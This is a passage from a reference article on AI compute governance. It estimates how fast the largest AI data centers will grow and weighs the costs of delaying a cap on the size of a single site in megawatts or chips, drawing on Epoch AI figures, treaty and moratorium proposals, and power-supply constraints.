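China is adding much more generating capacity than the United States but has fewer advanced chips. It connected 429 GW to its grid in 2024, about ten times the American figure, according to the Delaware Valley Journal, a regional American news site. Wind and solar made up 83% of this, but China also added 54 GW of coal and gas plants. A 5 GW campus with a 20% reserve would need 6 GW of capacity, about as much as the coal and gas plants China added every six weeks that year.

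China's AI sites are nevertheless small. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the computing capacity of roughly 80,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in January. American export controls limit China's access to the best foreign chips, and Huawei can't yet make enough of its own to make up the shortfall.

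A Chinese company could probably power a 5 GW site sooner than an American company could, but would struggle to fill it with chips by 2030. Less efficient chips also need more electricity for the same work, so a Chinese site could one day use the most power without having the most computing capacity. For the next few years, the largest site by either measure will probably be in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment found that the United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined seemed to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

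## Whether power limits make it cheaper to delay a cap

The record size of a single AI site will probably keep rising until 2030, though more slowly than it has since 2024. Governments that took two years to agree on a cap would face a bigger site than today's, but perhaps not a much bigger one. Whether that makes the delay cheap depends on what the cap is for. (Calculations below that have no named source are this reference's own.)

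### What people have proposed

None of the best-known proposals sets a maximum size for a single site. Some would stop construction, and others would limit how companies train models or how capable those models may become.

| Proposal | Date | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | November 2025 | No training runs above 10^24 operations |
| New York bill S.9144 | February 2026 | No permits for new data centers above 20 MW for three years |
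| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, US Congress | March 2026 (House version in June) | No new or expanded data centers until Congress passes a wider law |
| New York governor's order | July 2026 | Pause of up to a year on new data centers of 50 MW or more |
| Proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist | November 2026 | Shared limits on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, wants a treaty because it thinks the most likely result of anyone building superhuman AI with present methods is a catastrophe (*Summary*, 2026). The full treaty text, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would also restrict some research and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The drafters write in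 *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) that they aren't policymakers and mean the text as an illustration.

Site size hardly matters under such a treaty. The time a site needs for a training run is:

Time (seconds) = operations ÷ (H100-equivalents × 2 × 10^15 × share of peak speed achieved)

If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, Colossus 2 could do 10^24 operations in about 14 minutes, and sixteen H100s could do the same number in two and a half years. The treaty would therefore have to regulate a single room of chips as well as a gigawatt campus.

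The moratorium bill in Congress comes closer to a facility cap. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) describes an immediate federal halt, and *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) adds that the halt would cover expansions of existing sites. That would amount to capping each site at its size on the day the law took effect. But Fortune (2026) reported in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

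The 2026 calls to pace AI development are about models and how companies build them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower development at the frontier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things, without setting limits on them: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing among uses.

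Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account, he suggested on November 22 that companies agree on levels of pretraining loss that none would cross until it could monitor and understand its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

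### Four measures of the cost

One can measure the cost of delaying a cap by how much the largest site grows during the delay, how many sites exceed the cap, how much computing capacity governments would have to exempt or shut down, or what models companies train in the meantime. The cost of the same two-year delay can look low on one measure and high on another.

#### Growth of the largest site

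If the record for a single site doubles at a steady rate, a two-year delay multiplies it by:

Growth factor = 2^(24 ÷ doubling time in months)

The table starts from the 1,246 MW of IT power that Colossus 2 had at the end of November 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Largest site in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 5.3 times | 6.6 GW |
| 20 months | 2.3 times | 2.9 GW |
| Power frozen | 1 (no growth) | 1.2 GW |

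The first row continues the trend since mid-2024. Epoch AI's 90% confidence range for the trend's doubling time is 8 to 13 months, so the growth factor could be between 3.6 and 8. But to reach 6.6 GW by late 2028, one owner would have to add more than 220 MW a month, nearly four times Colossus 2's average pace.

The 20-month figure has some support. Epoch AI also fitted a line with a bend to six past records and five projected ones. The bend fell between the past and projected records, and after it the record doubled about every 20 months. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because it depends on only five projected points. Known construction implies slightly slower growth. If Microsoft finishes its 2,263 MW Wisconsin campus on time and nobody builds anything larger, the record will grow 1.8 times in two years.

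A factor of about two is therefore a reasonable estimate. Power is unlikely to stay at today's level, because Colossus 2 alone should add almost 300 MW by early 2027. The case with power frozen at that level is still useful for separating growth due to more electricity from growth due to better chips.

#### Computing at frozen power

A site's computing capacity is its power multiplied by the computing it gets from each watt. The computing record has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year and the power record by a factor of 2.3, so computing per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

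The doubling times lead to the same result. Computing doubles every 7 months and power every 10, so computing per watt doubles every 23 months (1/7 − 1/10 = 0.043 doublings a month).

This method is rough because Epoch AI calculated the two growth rates from different sets of record-holders, and both rates have wide margins of error. But the result matches the 40% yearly improvement that Epoch AI reports for AI hardware in general. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses older data from 2019 to 2025, found that computing doubled every 9 months and power every 13, which implies that computing per watt improved slightly more slowly, by a third each year.

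At these rates, computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 over two years. So even if no site used more power than Colossus 2 does now, the largest site in late 2028 could have around 3 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.5 million today.

That doubling requires a new campus or a complete refit. If an owner replaced a fifth of an existing site's servers each year and kept its power constant, the site's compute would grow by only about 18% in two years. But several new campuses will open by 2028. Stargate New Mexico is due to have 2.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, about two and a half times as many as Colossus 2.

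A cap in megawatts and a cap in chips would therefore soon allow different amounts of computing. Suppose governments set a limit today of either 1 GW of IT power or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. With the chips at Colossus 2, the two limits allow about the same amount of computing. Two years later, the power limit would allow nearly 2.5 million H100-equivalents, while an owner could reach the chip limit with about 490 MW. To keep a power limit from allowing more computing, officials would have to lower it by 30% every year.

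If power were frozen, delaying a cap until 2028 would also matter more for a chip cap than for a power cap. The largest site would draw no more power than today's largest, but it would be at twice the limit of a chip cap set at today's record.

#### Sites above the cap

The number of sites above a cap matters because their owners will fight it. The next table uses Epoch AI's latest figures for today's sites and its projections for those under construction.

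| Cap | Sites above it now | Sites above it at the end of 2028, if built as planned |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW of IT power | 5 | At least 10 |
| 1 GW | 2 | At least 6 |
| 1.5 GW | 0 | 5 |
| 2 GW | 0 | 1 |
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 2 | 10 to 13 |

The last row relies partly on projections from June, so it is less certain than the others. The low figure leaves out Google's Goodnight campus because its developer has cut back the plans, Abu Dhabi because of the Iranian attacks, and Prometheus because Epoch AI has lowered its estimates. The counts for 500 MW and 1 GW are minimums because Epoch AI doesn't yet list every site that could open by then.

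The effect of delay is clearest with a 1.5 GW cap. If it took effect now, it wouldn't affect any operating site. At the end of 2028, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and SpaceXAI would each have one campus over the limit. A 2 GW cap introduced after a two-year wait would affect only Microsoft.

Estimates near the threshold could easily be wrong. New Carlisle is only 4% over 1 GW, a gap far smaller than the margin of error in Epoch AI's estimate. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are the only sites over 1 GW today, and Anthropic uses both, so it would be among the first companies affected by a 1 GW cap.

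#### Capacity to exempt or shut down

Today's two largest sites exceed 1 GW by a combined 283 MW. By the end of 2028, the six named sites would exceed it by a combined 4.5 GW or so, about 16 times as much. Measured in computing power, the excess would grow even faster, from about 0.3 million H100-equivalents to roughly 8 million, because the newer sites will have better chips.

An owner that had to comply could move its excess servers to a smaller site with spare power, if it had one. The buildings, land and utility works, which cost $12 billion per gigawatt, would stay behind. At that price, owners would have about $3.4 billion tied up in unusable facilities if a 1 GW cap took effect now, and $54 billion if it took effect at the end of 2028.

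Governments would probably exempt existing sites instead, as New York did for projects whose permit applications were complete. That would avoid most of the dispute but make delay more harmful in another way, because a long public negotiation would give every large company a reason to start building. If nobody could build above 1 GW after 2028, a 2 GW campus finished before then would be rare and valuable. Governments could weaken that incentive by announcing at the start of negotiations that the exemption will cover only what is already operating that day.

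#### Models trained in the meantime

Power limits have the least effect on this measure. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could do 10^26 operations in about a day, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. A company could therefore train hundreds of such models in two years at a single site of today's size. In practice, companies train far fewer because they also need the chips for experiments and customers.

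凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's newly published charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. At that pace, Anthropic alone would produce about 18 in two years. Some may be updates of earlier models, so the count is a poor measure of how much more capable the last would be than the first.

The speed of research may be a better guide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's work from inside the company in October 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace rose no further, a two-year delay would allow about as much progress as four years at the 2025 pace. Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators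 found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Governments would also find this consequence of delay harder to reverse than the others. They can order a campus to switch off some of its servers, but a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another site and run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

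### Reasons to wait

Slower growth is the best argument for delaying a cap. On present construction plans, the largest site will grow from 1,246 MW to 1,531 MW by the end of 2027 and 2,263 MW by the end of 2028. It would grow by less than 300 MW during a one-year delay, but by over 700 MW more if the delay lasted a second year. Governments would lose little by taking the time to write a good rule if they could finish within a year.

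People who want a cap soon would reply that computing capacity matters more than megawatts. In June, Epoch AI expected QTS Cedar Rapids, a campus in Iowa, to have 3.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027, more than twice what Colossus 2 has now. By that measure, the period in which delay does little harm would end within the first year. That date may slip, because Epoch AI had also expected the Iowa site to have almost a million by mid-November 2026, but it wasn't among the five largest at the end of that month.

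Governments also need time to settle what counts as one site. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, and Microsoft will own those in an expansion that the same developer is building. These would be two sites under a law that counts by owner, but could be one under a law that counts by shared power and networking. A vague rule would encourage companies to put each half of a campus under a different owner.

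Inspection also takes time, and how much depends on the kind of cap. For a power cap, officials could put meters on the grid connection and on any generators at the site. Satellite estimates would help them choose where to look but couldn't prove a small violation, because a site that Epoch AI estimated at 1.2 GW could plausibly have anything from about 0.9 to 1.7 GW. For a chip cap, inspectors would have to go inside and track deliveries. The MIRI treaty would need the most work, because its inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing and look for clusters as small as 17 H100s.

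Governments could limit expansion while officials negotiate by agreeing on a simple temporary cap, such as no site above 2 GW of facility power, and replacing it when the inspectors were ready. Colossus 2, the largest site, needs at most about 1.7 GW today, so no owner would have to switch anything off, though SpaceXAI might have to change its plans for 2027. A temporary cap would still need the support of both the United States and China, and they might take almost as long to agree on it as on a permanent one.

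### Reasons not to wait

#### Equipment due from 2028

The current power shortage is partly due to companies waiting for machines they have already ordered. GE Vernova's yearly output of gas turbines is due to rise in 2028 and again by 2030, and engine and fuel cell makers are expanding faster. New pipelines and the first results of PJM's reformed grid studies should also arrive in 2028 and 2029. Power supply therefore limits the largest sites most in the next year or two, when a cap would have the least effect. If a government relied on the shortage instead of a cap, the limit on growth would weaken as supply improved.

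The machines may arrive late or go to other customers. Meta's gas plants in Ohio and the pipeline in New Mexico both show how far schedules can slip. Such delays would make waiting to impose a cap less harmful than the order books suggest. But late turbines still arrive, so the period in which waiting does little harm would last only months or perhaps a year longer.

#### Money spent on private power plants

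Owners who build their own power plants have more to lose from a cap. A plant for an off-grid site costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If a 1 GW cap took effect after an owner had finished a 2 GW off-grid campus, half of its $10 billion plant would be unused. The owner couldn't sell the spare electricity, because the site has no grid connection.

Still, this is a smaller problem than the chips and buildings. Turbines and engines have a busy resale market, and the owner of a plant with a grid connection could sell power to a region that needs it. PJM, for example, fell 6.8 GW short in its last capacity auction. Some owners might accept becoming a power company as a second choice.

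#### More sites instead of bigger ones

If power is hard to get in one place, a company can build in several. The four or five largest campuses then grow slowly while total capacity keeps rising, so anyone who tracks only the record campus size will underestimate the consequences of delaying a cap. Today's two sites above 1 GW have only about 15% of the IT power that Epoch AI tracks, and its list covers less than half of the world's AI computing.

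Splitting a training run across sites also weakens the cap. The 10 GW run that Sevilla and Troynikov sketched for Epoch AI would use a dozen sites. Each would need about 830 MW, so all of them could comply with a 1 GW limit.

A law could treat campuses as one site when fast private links join them for training. Officials would then have to know how companies use their networks, which is much harder to observe than cooling towers. That difficulty would be a reason to start work on the rules early, before companies spend billions on the links.

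#### Better algorithms

The most serious objection to a facility cap, whenever it takes effect, is that training a model of a given capability takes less and less computing. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the computing behind Claude models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

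To do 10^26 operations in three months at 40% of peak speed, a company needs about 16,000 H100-equivalents, or 14 MW of IT power with the chips at Colossus 2. Training in 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower, would roughly double both figures. A 1 GW site could do 35 to 75 times as many operations in the same time. These models could therefore have been trained well within a 1 GW cap, whenever it took effect.

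In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that depends on monitoring large amounts of computing. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier to run than treaty designers had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about AI hardware, was less alarmed. "Most" models doesn't mean all of them, and Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest, took about 3 × 10^26 operations. Newer methods might cut that to 10^26, but a more dangerous model might still need much more. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company has delayed until January 2027, to take around 1.5 × 10^27 operations. By the calculation above, training it over three months in 16-bit arithmetic would need only about 410 MW. So if Nesov is right, treaties that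 limit operations may still restrict the largest models, but a gigawatt cap wouldn't restrict this one either.

Some algorithms work well only at large scale, so a company confined to small sites would miss part of their benefit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design saves 10% on a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company limited to 1 GW sites wouldn't miss much, though, because a site of that size can already handle larger runs than any described here.

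Finding better algorithms takes computing as well, since researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress depends on both:

Software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Suppose a company's research computing would otherwise grow 3.3 times a year, like the record for a single site. In this model, if that computing were frozen for two years and labor stayed the same, the company would end the period progressing at about a third of the pace it would otherwise have reached. Its total progress over the two years would be a little more than half what it would have been without the freeze. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors limits on research computing, and Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

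A cap on facility size would limit a company's research computing only if the company couldn't get more computing elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, uses chips at both Colossus sites, at New Carlisle and at several smaller campuses. The argument for a cap based on research computing therefore supports limiting each company's total more than limiting each site, and delay does harm mainly because companies keep adding to that total.

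### Whether a shortage can do the work of a cap

A power shortage has one advantage over a cap, which is that it already exists and nobody had to negotiate it. It has probably delayed Stargate New Mexico and part of Prometheus. Someone who wants AI to grow more slowly might reasonably ask whether governments should leave the shortage alone.

A power shortage mostly raises the price of power, and the companies with the largest sites can pay it. When the utility AEP Ohio paused new connections for data centers, Meta got approval for a 400 MW gas plant beside its Prometheus campus and soon raised the plan to 700 MW, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Under a size cap, Meta would have had no use for the extra plant. The pause probably held back smaller developers more, since they couldn't afford their own gas plants.

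A shortage also leads companies to invest in more supply. High prices are why turbine makers are adding machines and engine makers have entered the market. A cap that people expected to last would discourage that investment, because an owner who couldn't use more than 1 GW at a site wouldn't order generators for 3 GW. This would begin when companies started to expect a lasting cap, which could be well before it took effect.

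A power shortage also affects some countries more than others. American companies are short of power, while Chinese companies have plenty of power and too few chips. If the United States chose to leave its shortage in place, it would slow its own sites without getting any promise from China in return. Many officials would find that harder to accept than a treaty with inspectors on both sides. Pachocki's proposal would also let companies cross each level once they could monitor their models well enough, whereas a shortage ends when the turbines arrive, even if companies can't yet do that monitoring.

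Governments could turn the present limits on power into something like a size cap. Utilities and state regulators already review large grid connections, gas pipelines and air permits, and a law could require any of them to refuse projects above a certain size. That would be quicker to set up than a new inspectorate. But states compete for these projects. Mississippi let SpaceXAI run turbines without permits, and a developer who met a firm limit in one state would look for another as accommodating as Mississippi.
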